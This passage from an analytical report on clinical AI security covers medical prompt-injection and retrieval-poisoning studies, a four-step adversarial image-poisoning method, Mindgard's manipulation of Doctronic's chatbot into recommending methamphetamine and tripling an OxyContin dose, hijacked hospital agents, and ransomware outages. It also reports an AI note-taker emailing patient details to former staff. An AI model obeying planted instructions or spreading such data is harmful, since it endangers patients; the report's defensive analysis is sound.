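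Newer models have since superseded all six. Even the studies published in 2026 have mostly tested models from 2024 and 2025, so these success rates may not apply to the models patients use now.

### Who could carry out the attack

In these conversations, the attacker is someone other than the patient who can change the patient's message before it reaches the model, for example through a malicious browser extension or a compromised plug-in. An extension that can rewrite a message can usually rewrite the page too, so the attacker may find the model's weakness convenient but doesn't need it. The extension could replace the model's answer on the patient's screen, or change the dose on an ordinary health website.

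An attacker who hides the instruction in a document doesn't need to control anyone's computer. Clusmann and colleagues point out that hospitals often receive images from outside radiologists, sometimes on an unprotected disc. The person with the strongest motive may be an ordinary patient who is tired of waiting and adds a hidden sentence to her own referral letter to make her case look urgent. This would harm other patients by pushing them down the queue, but it is closer to the workarounds that Slee defends than to sabotage.

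Lee and colleagues conclude that offering medical language models directly to patients is premature. Their simulated conversations involved no clinician, which is realistic for a chatbot. However, a patient normally needs a prescription to obtain thalidomide. The danger is more immediate with products that anyone can buy, such as ginseng, or where software issues prescriptions itself, as in Utah's pilot.

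A success rate also doesn't show how badly patients would be hurt. Lee, Jang and Choi (2026), in *MPIB*, a set of test cases for medical prompt injection, therefore grade each answer from 0 to 4 for severity and report two rates:

attack success rate = share of attacked cases with severity ≥ 2

clinical harm event rate = share of attacked cases with severity ≥ 3

They tested 13 freely available models and found that lowering the first rate does not always lower the second. Answers of moderate severity made up a larger share of the failures when the instruction was in a retrieved document than when it was in the user's question.

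The rates are probably too high. Another language model graded the answers, and about 27% of its gradings were unusable. The researchers counted every unusable grading as the worst outcome. This is cautious, but it means that even a perfectly safe model might appear to do harm.

### False entries in a medical library

An attacker can also plant a false entry, with no hidden instruction, in the library that a RAG system searches. Three things have to happen for it to do harm:

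P(harm) = P(entry gets into the library) × P(system retrieves it) × P(harmful answer, given that it does)

The test cases in *MPIB* include a poisoned document from the start, so they measure only the last factor. *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured the last two together, in systems with a library of medical images paired with reports or diagnoses. When a user submits an image, a program called the retriever finds the most similar image in the library and gives its text to the language model.

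Earlier attacks of this kind usually relied on the attacker knowing what users would ask. Yang and colleagues assumed only that the attacker had a sample of similar library entries, which they think the attacker could collect by using the system. Their attack had four steps.

1. The retriever converts each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar images have similar numbers. The researchers sorted the sample into 40 groups of similar images. Chest X-rays look much alike, so a few groups can cover most of what users will submit.
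2. For each group, they calculated a typical embedding and chose a genuine image close to it.
3. They altered that image with PGD, the method used for adversarial examples, to bring its embedding closer to the typical one. No pixel could change by more than 16 steps out of 255. The altered image was then a close match for many possible queries.
4. They had GPT-5 rewrite the accompanying text. Crude errors would not have worked well, because models often notice and correct them. Instead, the new text made a finding sound less serious, replaced a disease with another that looks similar, or recommended a scan in six months rather than immediately.

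The 40 false entries made up less than 1% of each library. The table shows GPT-5's results on four of the tasks. Where the attack had to get past retrieval, the results are averaged over two retrievers. The scores are adjusted for guessing, so 0% is no better than chance and 100% is perfect.

| Task | No library | Clean library | Poisoned library | Only cases where a false entry was retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
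| Yes/no questions, chest X-rays (IU-Xray) | 88.3% | 93.9% | 92.8% | 87.4% |
| Yes/no questions, chest X-rays (MIMIC-CXR) | 61.3% | 73.2% | 65.1% | 50.0% |
| Type of bowel tissue | 45.4% | 92.0% | 73.0% | 0% |
| Cancer in lymph nodes | 13.1% | 37.2% | 32.0% | 1.0% |

The attack reduced performance by an average of 8.78% across all five models and all tasks. This average can mislead, as the last column shows. Most users would have noticed nothing, because the system did not retrieve a false entry for their image. When it retrieved one for a bowel tissue image, GPT-5 did no better than guessing.

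On all four tasks, GPT-5 still did better with the poisoned library than with no library, so removing the library to avoid the attack would have caused more errors than the attack did. On another task, a set of multiple-choice questions, GPT-5 scored about 71% with the poisoned library and 75% without a library. The results on the four tasks illustrate the fourth premise, that a successful attack on a useful tool does not by itself show that people would be better off without the tool.

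The experiment made the attack easier by giving the model only the closest entry, so a false report had no genuine one to contradict it. The researchers also added the entries themselves, so the experiment did not measure the first factor in the formula. *How to make Medical AI Systems safer* notes that many libraries take regular updates from users or automated feeds, which would let an outsider contribute. A library containing only a hospital's own checked reports would be exposed mainly to insiders.

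In *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools*, a preprint from Mount Sinai in New York, Omar, Gorenshtien and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models a choice between a genuine guideline and a tampered copy for 500 invented patients. The tampered copy might lack an allergy warning or give the wrong dose. The models chose the tampered copy in 40.6% of 10,500 decisions, compared with the 50% expected from choosing at random.

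The models tended to pick whichever version came first, doing so 72.7% of the time. They chose correctly in 82.3% of cases when the genuine guideline came first, but in only 36.7% when the tampered one did. An attacker who can push a false document to the top of the search results therefore makes the system more likely to retrieve it and the model more likely to pick it. The preprint also gives separate failure rates for each kind of tampering, but these are unreliable because the cases behind them add up to about 12,000, which is more than the total.

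The test was also somewhat artificial, because the models had to pick one of two excerpts and could not look up the publisher's own copy as a careful doctor would.

### Believing false details

Other studies from Mount Sinai tested whether models accept false statements in the material they receive. In one, published in Communications Medicine in August 2025, researchers wrote fictional cases that each contained one invented disease, symptom or test. According to Medindia's *Do AI Chatbots Blindly Repeat Medical Misinformation?*, chatbots confidently explained conditions that do not exist, and a one-line caution that the information might be inaccurate cut these errors by nearly half. Omar and colleagues report that error rates in their earlier work on invented details ranged from 50% to 83%, depending on the model.

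A larger study appeared in Lancet Digital Health in February 2026. The researchers gave nine models real hospital discharge summaries with one false recommendation added, health myths from Reddit, and 300 short scenarios that clinicians had checked. *Healthcare AI repeats lies*, in Becker's Hospital Review, says the researchers analysed more than a million prompts and that several models treated the falsehoods as real medical guidance.

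These studies measure how readily models accept false information. Nobody broke into a system or overrode the operator's instructions, and the false detail could just as well have come from a doctor's mistake as from an attacker. The studies are therefore evidence about ordinary error as much as about security. A person who relied on the same discharge summary might also repeat its false recommendation, so a fair comparison between models and doctors would require doctors to read the same notes.

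Models' tendency to accept false statements still matters for security because it makes attacks simpler. An attacker who can add a line to a patient's record doesn't need to hide a command in it if a plausible false statement is enough to mislead the model.

### Reminders and warnings

The easiest defence is to add a sentence to the model's instructions. Another Mount Sinai study, published in Communications Medicine in September 2026, tested short safety reminders on 20 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Its cases contained openly unsafe orders rather than hidden ones. UA.News' *Safety reminders reduced potentially harmful AI choices* gives the example of an order to skip recommended follow-up blood tests to reduce workload. The order might be presented as urgent or as coming from a supervisor. The model chose one of four actions, such as obeying, continuing the tests or asking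 a clinician.

The reminders reduced harmful choices from 16.6% to 10.1% and helped 19 of the 20 models. That is a worthwhile gain from adding a sentence or two, but about 60% of the harmful choices remained. Market Business News reports that the researchers call the study a proof of concept and do not claim to estimate the risk in working hospitals.

An attacker would not have to stop at one attempt. If each had an independent 10.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be

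1 − (1 − 0.101)¹⁰ ≈ 66%

In practice, repeating the same request would work less well than this, because the models' choices fell into the same category in 80.4% of groups of ten identical runs. An attacker would do better to change the wording each time. The study did not test people who were trying to get round the reminder.

Warnings against hidden instructions have had mixed results. Clusmann and colleagues told their models to answer ethically, which reduced successful attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8% but did not significantly reduce them on the other three models. They also had a second copy of the model check the first one's answer and look for malicious content in the image. This did not solve the problem either, because the second copy reads the same hidden instruction.

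### Filters, training and source checks

A filter is meant to remove hostile text before it reaches the main model. Lee, Jang and Choi describe a design in which one small language model strips suspicious commands from the user's question and another neutralises instructions in retrieved documents. Such a filter can also delete legitimate medical instructions, such as a GP's request for a repeat blood test. It also can't detect false documents that contain no hidden commands, such as Yang and colleagues' false entries, which contained only plausible medical text. Filters for unusual images, unusual text or mismatched image-text pairs hardly changed how often the system retrieved those entries.

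Developers can also train a model to rank its instructions. They show it many examples in which a document conflicts with the operator's instructions, and reward it for following the operator. Clusmann and colleagues suggest that the ethical prompt may have worked on Claude 3.5 Sonnet because of better training of a related kind, which teaches models to put ethical behaviour ahead of blind obedience. The later successful attack on Claude 4.5 Sonnet shows that training had not solved the problem by October 2025.

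Ranking instructions can teach a model not to follow commands in a referral letter, but the model must still rely on most of what the letter says to be useful. A false blood result or a tampered dose is not an instruction, so a model that ranks instructions perfectly could still accept it.

Source checks are more promising for medical libraries because they don't depend on the model's judgement. As with training data, it helps to record where each entry came from. Ordinary software can also verify signatures and accept guidelines only from named publishers. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* recommends such checks together with sandboxing, which isolates retrieved material so that it can do less damage. If Omar and colleagues' models had searched a library of signed guidelines, software could have rejected the tampered copies before they reached the models.

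Letters and patients' messages are harder to secure, since a hospital cannot restrict them to a few trusted publishers. Many letters will arrive unsigned, and patients can write anything. The hospital could remove invisible text, which would stop the white sentence in the example but not a false statement in visible text.

The hospital could also take some decisions away from the model. A rule might send every letter that mentions rectal bleeding to a nurse, whatever urgency the model suggests. Lee, Jang and Choi used similar fixed rules that check for warning symptoms to help label the cases in *MPIB*. A hidden sentence cannot override such a rule, although an attacker who can edit the letter could still delete the symptom. The rule would also send the nurse many letters that the model had judged correctly, so the hospital would lose some of the time it hoped to save.

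## Utah's pilot of prescription renewals by AI

Since around the start of 2026, patients in Utah have been able to renew some of their medicines by answering questions from an AI system made by Doctronic, a New York telehealth company. With this system, words can lead to treatment more directly than with most clinical AI, because its decision can become an order at a pharmacy. Utah is trying limits on the system similar to the fixed rules a hospital can use to keep a language model from deciding how urgent a referral is.

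### What the system may renew

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) contains the terms of the pilot. Despite its title, it is the contract that the parties signed in October 2025.

A patient proves her identity through an outside verification company, then uploads a photograph of her pill bottle or an old label. Doctronic's software checks that the name matches and reads the drug and dose. It then looks her up in Surescripts, a nationwide network of prescription records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, it passes the case to a doctor. Otherwise the AI asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and blood tests. If it judges a renewal appropriate, it authorises another 30, 60 or 90 days' supply. Becker's Hospital Review's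 *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* gave the price as four dollars.

The AI cannot start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance, a drug the law restricts because people may abuse it. It may renew only the drugs on a list, or formulary, attached to the agreement. The original list has 192 entries, though press reports usually give 190, and ranges from vitamins and hay fever tablets to antidepressants and blood thinners. It includes ibuprofen and several similar drugs but no opioid painkillers, although some reports say that it excludes drugs for pain.

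The agreement reduces the doctors' role in three phases. In the first, a doctor reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In the second, the AI sends the renewal and a doctor reviews it afterwards. In the third, doctors review only 5% to 10% of renewals each month. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and may refer it to a Doctronic doctor.

Utah normally allows only licensed professionals to authorise prescriptions. The state's AI office can arrange a temporary exemption, which it calls regulatory mitigation, if the agency responsible for the rule agrees. In this pilot, the Division of Professional Licensing promises not to act against the AI's renewals for 12 months, as long as Doctronic follows the agreement. The exemption does not cover the company's other services, and injured patients can still sue.

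Each renewal carries a licensed doctor's name. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the licensing standards for these doctors as "untouched". That is hard to reconcile with the agreement, in which the Division also promises not to enforce rules on unprofessional conduct against a doctor whose only role in a renewal is as its named prescriber.

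### The Mindgard test

In March 2026, Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* reported that the security firm Mindgard had used direct prompt injection to manipulate Doctronic's public chatbot. The chatbot falsely stated that the authorities had suspended Covid-19 vaccines, and it recommended methamphetamine as a treatment. It also wrote a note that tripled a patient's dose of OxyContin, an opioid painkiller.

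Mindgard sells tools for testing the security of AI, so it gains from publicity about weak systems. It told Axios that it reported the problem to Doctronic twice in January, and that Doctronic's support desk closed each report two days later.

Doctronic and the state both said that Mindgard had tested the wrong system. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-chief executive, told MedCity News in *The Saga of Utah’s Rx Refill Bot* that the Utah version gets the patient's list of drugs from their records, checks doses against outside databases and refers unusual behaviour to a doctor. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, replied that his firm could neither prove nor disprove that another version existed.

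The agreement supports Pavelle in part, since it requires an identity check and a search of pharmacy records before a renewal. But it also says that Doctronic's "health assistant", the agreement's name for the public product, will question the patient. Pavelle and Garraghan agree that language models in general have this weakness, so the model in Utah probably has it too. The Next Web's *Utah let AI prescribe medicine* (2026), an opinion article, calls the difference between the versions reassuring but not conclusive. Mindgard's results do not give a value of *s*, the share of attacks that succeed, for the Utah system. Neither does Doctronic's claim that its AI matched doctors' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases, because those were ordinary consultations, not attempts to deceive the AI.

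Pavelle also said that unsafe text "doesn't authorize a prescription". This is true of the public chatbot, but less so of the pilot. After the first phase, the AI's conclusion that a renewal is appropriate will be enough to send the order if the other checks pass, so a patient could obtain a prescription by typing text that misleads the model.

False text might also mislead a doctor. Mindgard's *Doctronic is Now Accepting New Patients (and Unsafe Instructions)* claims that the chatbot's notes go to a real doctor. Pavelle told Axios that a licensed doctor reviews every prescription outside Utah, so the safety of the public service depends on what that doctor notices. A doctor is more likely to notice a tripled opioid dose than a stomach ulcer left out of a note. Patients can lie to doctors in person too, but a doctor may assume that somebody has already checked a tidy summary. Mindgard did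 not show that any doctor had acted on a false note.

The company's best reply is that the pilot cannot supply OxyContin, because the drug is not on the list and the AI cannot change doses. Pavelle said the chatbot could be made to output a promise of such a prescription but could not alter the code that would block it. If that is right, Mindgard's most alarming example could not lead to a prescription in Utah. The reply does not settle what an attacker could do with the drugs that are on the list.

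The state also reviewed Mindgard's findings. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy concluded on its web page about the pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that the safeguards "substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users". But a security test is meant to find out what happens when somebody attacks the system, which typical users do not do.

### Putting the limits outside the model

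Pavelle's reply depends on the principle of least privilege. Suppose a patient asks for another 90 days of apixaban, a blood thinner. In a careless design, the model would write the prescription and the software would send whatever the model wrote. A safer design has five parts.

1. The model can only fill in a request form with the patient, drug, dose and number of days. It has no other connection to the pharmacy.
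2. Ordinary software checks the form against fixed rules that the model cannot change. The drug must be on the list, for example, and the dose must match the latest prescription in the pharmacy record.
3. Somebody else approves the order, using a login that the model does not have.
4. The system keeps a log of what the patient wrote, what the model read and how each check turned out. The model cannot edit or delete entries.
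5. When the model reads text from outside, such as a letter or a web page, its permissions fall. It might still be able to draft an order, but no longer to send one without approval.

The software sends the order only if

*c*₁ × *c*₂ × … × *c*ₙ × *m* = 1

where each *c* is 1 if a fixed check passes and 0 if it fails, and *m* is 1 if the model recommends the renewal. An attacker who completely controls the model can set *m* to 1. If the request is for OxyContin, the check against the list is 0, so the product is 0 and no prescription goes out. The attacker can obtain only those renewals that pass every other check.

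The agreement includes a closed list, a comparison with pharmacy records, a doctor's approval in the first phase and a log of every decision. The pilot page refers to "hard stops" against unauthorised dispensing of controlled substances. These are sensible choices, but the documents do not show how much of the checking is done by ordinary code and how much by the AI.

Reducing the AI's permissions after it reads outside text would be difficult here, because nearly everything it reads comes from the patient. If reading such text always meant that a doctor had to approve the renewal, every renewal would permanently need approval, and the pilot would save doctors much less time. Utah instead plans to drop prior approval once the AI has performed well enough, and the pilot would then rely more on the fixed checks.

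Doctronic also uses a second AI, called a guardian, to watch conversations for danger. Like the second model in Clusmann and colleagues' test, the guardian reads the same hostile text as the first AI, so it may catch crude attacks but is a weaker safeguard than a fixed rule.

| Attempt or error | Main safeguard | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Request for an opioid | Closed list | Software fails to enforce the list |
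| Request for a higher dose | Comparison with pharmacy records | The record itself is wrong |
| Use of another person's prescription | Identity check and name match | Somebody has stolen the person's identity |
| Renewal of a listed drug that has become unsafe | The AI's questions, and a doctor's review | False or missing answers, or a misled model |

### Wrong renewals of permitted drugs

The last row of the table is the most worrying. Suppose the patient on apixaban has started taking ibuprofen. The combination increases the risk of serious bleeding, but the fixed checks pass because apixaban is on the list, the dose is right and the patient is who she says she is. Pavelle says the system also checks a commercial drug database for interactions, but this works only if the system has a record of the ibuprofen. She may have bought it without a prescription, in which case it will not be in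 the pharmacy record. The system will then detect the interaction only if the AI asks about other medicines and she answers correctly.

The Insider's *В штате США Юта ИИ будет выписывать рецепты без надзора человека*, a Russian report based on an Associated Press story, similarly notes that the list includes anticoagulants that are dangerous for people with ulcers or internal bleeding.

Few attackers would want such a renewal. Pavelle joked that he did not know of a large black market for statins, and a stranger who wanted to harm a patient would first have to pass the identity check as her. A more likely attacker is a patient who wants to avoid a blood test or an appointment and gives whatever answers will get the tablets, though she could do the same with a busy doctor. The average harm, *H*, depends more on the drug than on how clever the attack is, since taking hay fever tablets needlessly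 for a month is much less dangerous than taking a blood thinner.

Refusing a renewal can also be dangerous, since a patient who runs out of apixaban may have a stroke. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other chief executive, points to about 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States among people who do not take their medicines as prescribed. That figure covers every reason for not taking them, including cost, so the pilot could prevent only a fraction of the deaths. But they are a reason to count delays as harm when setting the rules.

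Better evidence would reduce the risk without stopping the service. For drugs that need monitoring, the software could require a recent test result directly from a laboratory instead of relying on the patient's report. Patients without a result would have to see a clinician, which is inconvenient but may be what they need.

The list itself also has to be right. The original included a headache medicine containing butalbital, a barbiturate that can cause dependence, although the state's pilot page says the AI will not handle addictive substances. It also included flecainide, a treatment for irregular heartbeat that can itself cause dangerous heart rhythms. The state has since removed both drugs, but software that enforced the original list perfectly would have allowed them to be renewed.

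### The licensing board's objection and the first results

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They complained that they had learned of it only after it was live. They also argued that renewals are not routine, because each one requires a fresh clinical decision about dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. A patient who keeps renewing without that decision, they said, may spend years on the wrong treatment. Their letter supports caution because of ordinary error and does not mention hackers, but an attacker could exploit the weakness it describes.

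The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and that the pilot was already safe because a doctor was reviewing every renewal. This was a better answer to the request for immediate suspension than to the underlying objection, since the plan was to remove that review later. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and physician oversight. Doctors were still reviewing every renewal in early July, when ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that Doctronic expected to move to full automation soon.

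TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the results from the first five months. The figures below are approximate and scaled to 1,000 requests.

| AI's decision | Requests | Doctor agreed | Doctor disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renew | 720 | 655 | 65 wanted more information |
| Send to a doctor | 280 | 193 | 87 thought it overcautious |

If these rates held in the second phase, about 65 of every 1,000 requests would lead to a renewal that went to the pharmacy before a doctor asked for, say, a laboratory result. Such a renewal would not necessarily injure the patient. On its pilot page, the state reported no serious safety incidents after about three months, and the company had rated the AI's disagreements with doctors as minor-to-moderate risk at worst. According to the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the licensing board,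 the reviewing doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other.

The results provide little evidence of how well the system resists attacks. The reviewers work for Doctronic and judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient had lied or the AI had left something out, a reviewer could have agreed with a wrong decision. In a better test, independent doctors would interview some of the patients, and actors would try to deceive the system. The state has begun an independent evaluation and is having the company's reported data validated.

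Sampling in the third phase would provide even less protection. If somebody obtained ten improper renewals and doctors reviewed a random 10% of all renewals, the chance that they would see at least one of the ten is

1 − (1 − 0.10)¹⁰ ≈ 65%

At a 5% sampling rate, it is about 40%. Either way, the patient may have taken the drug by then, and the reviewer would still have to recognise the problem.

Utah has not suspended the pilot, but it has changed the terms. Under the original agreement, the first phase covered 250 patients in total. Now each group of medicines needs 250 separate renewals, and the AI office must approve the move to the second phase. Counting each group separately is an improvement, because 250 renewals of mostly blood pressure tablets would reveal little about blood thinners. The licensing board also has a working group that meets the AI office regularly. The original 12-month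 term ran to October 2026, and the state says the office must decide on any continuation.

Meanwhile, the state has been giving AI wider powers elsewhere. Michelle Mello, a health policy professor at Stanford, has warned of "scope creep", in which a system gains functions after its approval with less scrutiny than it first received (TechTarget). In January, Doctronic's founders said they hoped to add some new prescriptions, such as antibiotics (Nolan, 2026, *As Utah gives AI the power to prescribe some drugs*).

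HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that another company's AI, from Nolla Health, began writing first prescriptions for acne in Utah in October. The system has no earlier prescription to compare, so it lacks one of the best checks in the Doctronic pilot. But Nolla's list is much safer, because it contains only eight skin creams and gels. Doctors review the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they go out, and a physician chosen by the licensing board oversees the reviews. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes a second new pilot, by August AI, that will renew prescriptions for stable adults and screen those patients for suicide risk.

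### Hospital agents with a doctor's login

Doctronic's AI has one narrow job, while a hospital agent may have many, such as reading referral letters, updating records, drafting orders and messaging patients. The easiest way to set up such an agent is to let it work under a doctor's login, which gives it every permission the doctor has.

That is risky if the agent reads a letter containing a hidden instruction. Bettelheim (2026), in *Health care's emerging risk*, reports experts' concern that an outsider could take over an agent working under a physician's supervision and use it to look up sensitive information and move between clinical systems. Agents with broad access might also change passwords or doctors' orders. The outsider would not need to steal the doctor's password, because the agent is already logged in.

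The remedy is to give the agent its own login, with access only to what the current task needs. Suppose a doctor who can open 200,000 patient records asks an agent to prepare for a clinic with 20 patients. If the agent can open only those 20 patients' records, someone who hijacks it can see 20 records instead of 200,000. If it can draft orders but not sign them, the doctor still has a chance to stop a false one. A separate login also lets investigators see which actions the agent took.

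Sean Kelly, an emergency physician and executive at the security company Imprivata, suggests giving AI agents credentials that let them do a task only for a specified time. This would help when people forget to switch an agent off. In 2024, an AI note-taker that nobody had attacked joined an Ontario hospital meeting through an old recurring invitation, transcribed a discussion of seven patients and emailed a summary to 65 people, some of whom no longer worked there. But a time limit alone is weak protection against an attacker, since software can copy thousands of records in a few minutes.

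A hospital can restrict only the agents it knows about. Imprivata surveyed 250 health security and AI strategy officials, and 72% of them said that people were deploying AI tools or agents without the IT department's formal approval. Imprivata sells access-control products, so it has an interest in this finding. Of the officials surveyed, 28% said their organisations already used agents routinely, and another 44% said theirs were testing them.

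## Ransomware and the sudden loss of AI tools

Hijacked agents are still mostly a future worry, but criminals have been shutting down hospital computers for years, usually with ransomware. They don't need to know anything about medicine or AI to do it.

### The Synnovis attack

On 3 June 2024, ransomware hit Synnovis, which runs the pathology laboratories for two London hospital trusts, Guy's and St Thomas' and King's College Hospital, and tests blood for GPs in six boroughs. The attack disabled almost all of the company's IT systems, according to SYNLAB's *Cyber Attack Update* (2024), a statement by Synnovis's chief executive. It disrupted how the analysers identified and processed samples, as well as the software that sent results to doctors. The laboratories went back to paper for many of these steps, which was much slower. The Independent's *Thousands of blood test samples set to be destroyed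 after NHS cyberattack* reported that GP practices could complete only 400 of their usual 10,000 blood tests a day.

NHS England's *Weekly Data* (2024) shows how slowly the service recovered. The table gives selected weeks.

| Week in 2024 | Laboratory capacity | Planned procedures postponed | Hospital appointments postponed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–9 June | 10% | 814 | 900 |
| 10–16 June | 30% | 383 | 1,301 |
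| 24–30 June | 54% | 136 | 1,517 |
| 22–28 July | 67% | 52 | 1,074 |
| 5–11 August | 85% | 13 | 53 |
| 12–18 August | 100% | 3 | 29 |

Over the ten weeks before capacity returned to normal, the shortfall added up to about four and a half weeks of normal testing, including an estimate for one missing week. The weekly figures also include 158 postponed cancer treatments and 191 organs that went to other trusts. Emergency departments stayed open throughout.

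By 22 September, the two trusts had postponed 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures, according to NHS England's *Update on cyber incident* (2024). NHS England describes its data as unvalidated, and the weekly figures for procedures add up to 1,857 rather than 1,710.

The harm to patients took longer to emerge. In November 2024, the local NHS board reported five cases of moderate harm, 114 of low harm and none of severe harm. Bloomberg later obtained NHS data showing two severe cases, according to Digital Health's *Synnovis cyber attack caused two cases of severe patient harm* (2025). In June 2025, King's College Hospital confirmed that a patient had died unexpectedly during the attack. The BBC's *Ransomware attack contributed to patient's death* (2025) reported that the hospital's investigation found several contributing factors, including a long wait for a blood test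 result. Claims Journal's *Cyberattack on UK Health Firm Contributed to Patient Death* (2025) calls this the first known case in which health officials publicly confirmed that a cyberattack had contributed to a death.

Nothing in these accounts suggests that the loss of an AI tool played a part. Synnovis lost the ordinary software that tracks blood samples and sends out results, and a hospital without AI would have lost it too.

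### Deaths during ransomware attacks

One hospital's investigation cannot show how often ransomware kills patients. The best evidence comes from *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026), which matches ransomware attacks on American hospitals with billing records from Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for people over 65. The data, described in an earlier manuscript by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, cover 74 attacks on 163 hospitals between 2016 and 2021.

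Comparing patients who arrived before an attack with those who arrived after it would be misleading, because ambulances often take the sickest patients elsewhere once an attack begins. The researchers therefore looked at patients who were already in hospital when it began. These patients had a different problem as a comparison group. People who are still in hospital on a given day tend to be sicker than those who have already gone home. To allow for this, the researchers measured the same gap at similar hospitals in the same state that nobody had attacked:

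effect = (*M*₁ − *M*₀ at attacked hospitals) − (*M*₁ − *M*₀ at comparison hospitals)

*M*₁ is the share of patients who died in hospital among those present on the day of the attack, and *M*₀ is the share among those who had arrived in the previous five weeks and left before that day. This difference-in-differences design assumes that without the attack, the gap between *M*₁ and *M*₀ would have been the same at both groups of hospitals, after adjusting for factors such as age and illness.

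Neprash and colleagues found that the death rate rose by 1.27 percentage points, compared with an average of 3.74%. That is a relative increase of 34%, or about one extra death for every 79 patients. When they used hospitals that were attacked later as the comparison group, the increase was 1.40 points, or 38%.

The true effect could be much smaller or larger. The standard error of the first estimate is 0.44 points, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4 to 2.1 points, a relative increase of 11% to 57%. Without the two largest attacks, the estimate falls only slightly, to 1.15 points, but its interval just includes zero. The estimate also depends on the choice of comparison hospitals. The earlier manuscript used a broader group and found an increase of 0.77 points, which was not statistically significant at the 5% level.

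That manuscript also found no similar increase in deaths within 30 days. Some patients who died in hospital might therefore have died soon afterwards anyway, although the study could not establish this. Ransomware probably kills some hospital patients, but the 34% figure is imprecise.

The data end in 2021, when hospitals used much less AI than they do now. The deaths probably came from losing records, test results and scans. In the first week of an attack, revenue from outpatient imaging fell by 44%. Most of these deaths therefore don't count towards *H*, the harm that relying less on AI would prevent.

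### Attacks in 2025 and 2026

US healthcare suffered 460 ransomware attacks in 2025, more than any other critical sector, according to FBI figures reported by the American Hospital Association (AHA, 2026). TechTarget's *FBI IC3* gives 278 for the same year, citing the same FBI report. The research company Comparitech counted 225 attacks on US healthcare in the first half of 2026, a rate closer to the higher figure. Comparitech may define an attack differently, so its count does not settle which FBI figure is right.

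Comparitech counted 410 attacks worldwide in that half-year, up from 360 in the previous one. TechTarget's *Healthcare ransomware attacks surge 14% amid growing cyberthreats* (2026) says 247 of the 410 hit hospitals, clinics and other care providers.

Many attacks do not visibly interrupt care. The Health Management Academy, a US organisation, found more than 65 that did between January 2022 and September 2026, according to The National's *How are hospitals preparing for increased cyber attacks and power cuts?* (2026). The Academy used news reports and announcements, so it will have missed some. Hospitals do not report every such incident to the federal government, according to *Cyberattacks on hospitals have disrupted patient care 65 times since 2022* (Van Alstin, 2026).

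Two attacks in October 2026 show how much the effects can differ. At the University of New Mexico, staff detected an intrusion at about 11:30 one morning and were told to unplug their computers about 40 minutes later. Its hospitals diverted ambulances and its clinics cancelled the day's appointments, but they planned to reopen the next day, according to Help Net Security's *Cyberattack disrupts University of New Mexico hospitals, extortion group claims attack* (2026). The short closure still mattered because the university runs the state's only top-level trauma centre. It is not clear whether the attackers used ransomware.

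University Hospitals in Cleveland disconnected its systems from the internet on 22 October after detecting unusual activity. News 5 Cleveland's *UH patients face longer phone waits as cyber incident disruption continues* reported that some patients still could not see test results or renew prescriptions online more than two weeks later, although the hospitals were open and most appointments went ahead. In both cases, the hospitals switched off systems themselves to contain the attack. An AI tool can therefore become unavailable even if the attackers never reach it.

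### Why there are no known attacks on AI output

None of the reports on these attacks describes an intruder changing a clinical AI's output, and none names an AI tool that went down. Rahi and colleagues' list of 44 threats to healthcare also included no recorded attack on clinical AI.

The lack of reports about lost AI tools probably reflects what people choose to record. McGlave and colleagues quote an employee of Universal Health Services, an American hospital chain attacked in 2020, who said doctors could not access X-rays or CT scans. Software that reads scans from the PACS would have had no images to analyze. Ransomware has very likely made AI tools unavailable somewhere, along with other hospital systems, without anyone counting the AI tools separately.

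Missing reports of altered output are harder to interpret. A ransomware gang has to announce itself to get paid, while someone who alters a diagnosis usually wants nobody to notice. Suppose there have been *n* such attacks, and each had an independent probability *d* of being discovered and made public. The chance that the public record would still be empty is

(1 − *d*)ⁿ

If *d* were 50%, the chance that ten attacks would all stay hidden would be about 0.1%. If *d* were 1%, there would be a 37% chance that even 100 attacks would all stay hidden. The lack of publicly known attacks is therefore good evidence against a wave of crude attacks, but weak evidence against a few careful ones.

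*d* may be low, because an attack can look like an ordinary error. After the Synnovis attack, a hospital took a year to confirm publicly that the attack had contributed to a death, even though the attack and its timing were public knowledge. A hospital that does not know it has been attacked is much less likely to link a death to the attack.

This uncertainty doesn't make hidden attacks probable. Criminals who have broken into a hospital can already make money by encrypting its files, and altering a scan would take more work for a less certain payment. The value of *a* for manipulated output is unknown but probably far lower than for ransomware.

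### How dependence on AI could worsen an outage

Losing AI that reads scans can harm a hospital that has reorganised its work around the software, but not one that has never used it. This harm does belong in *H*.

Staffing is the simplest example. Suppose a radiology department has to read 1,000 scans a day, and each radiologist can read 100 with AI or 80 without it. The department needs ten radiologists with AI and 13 without. If it cuts its staff to ten and the software stops, it can read only 800 scans a day:

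backlog = (1,000 − 10 × 80) × days without AI

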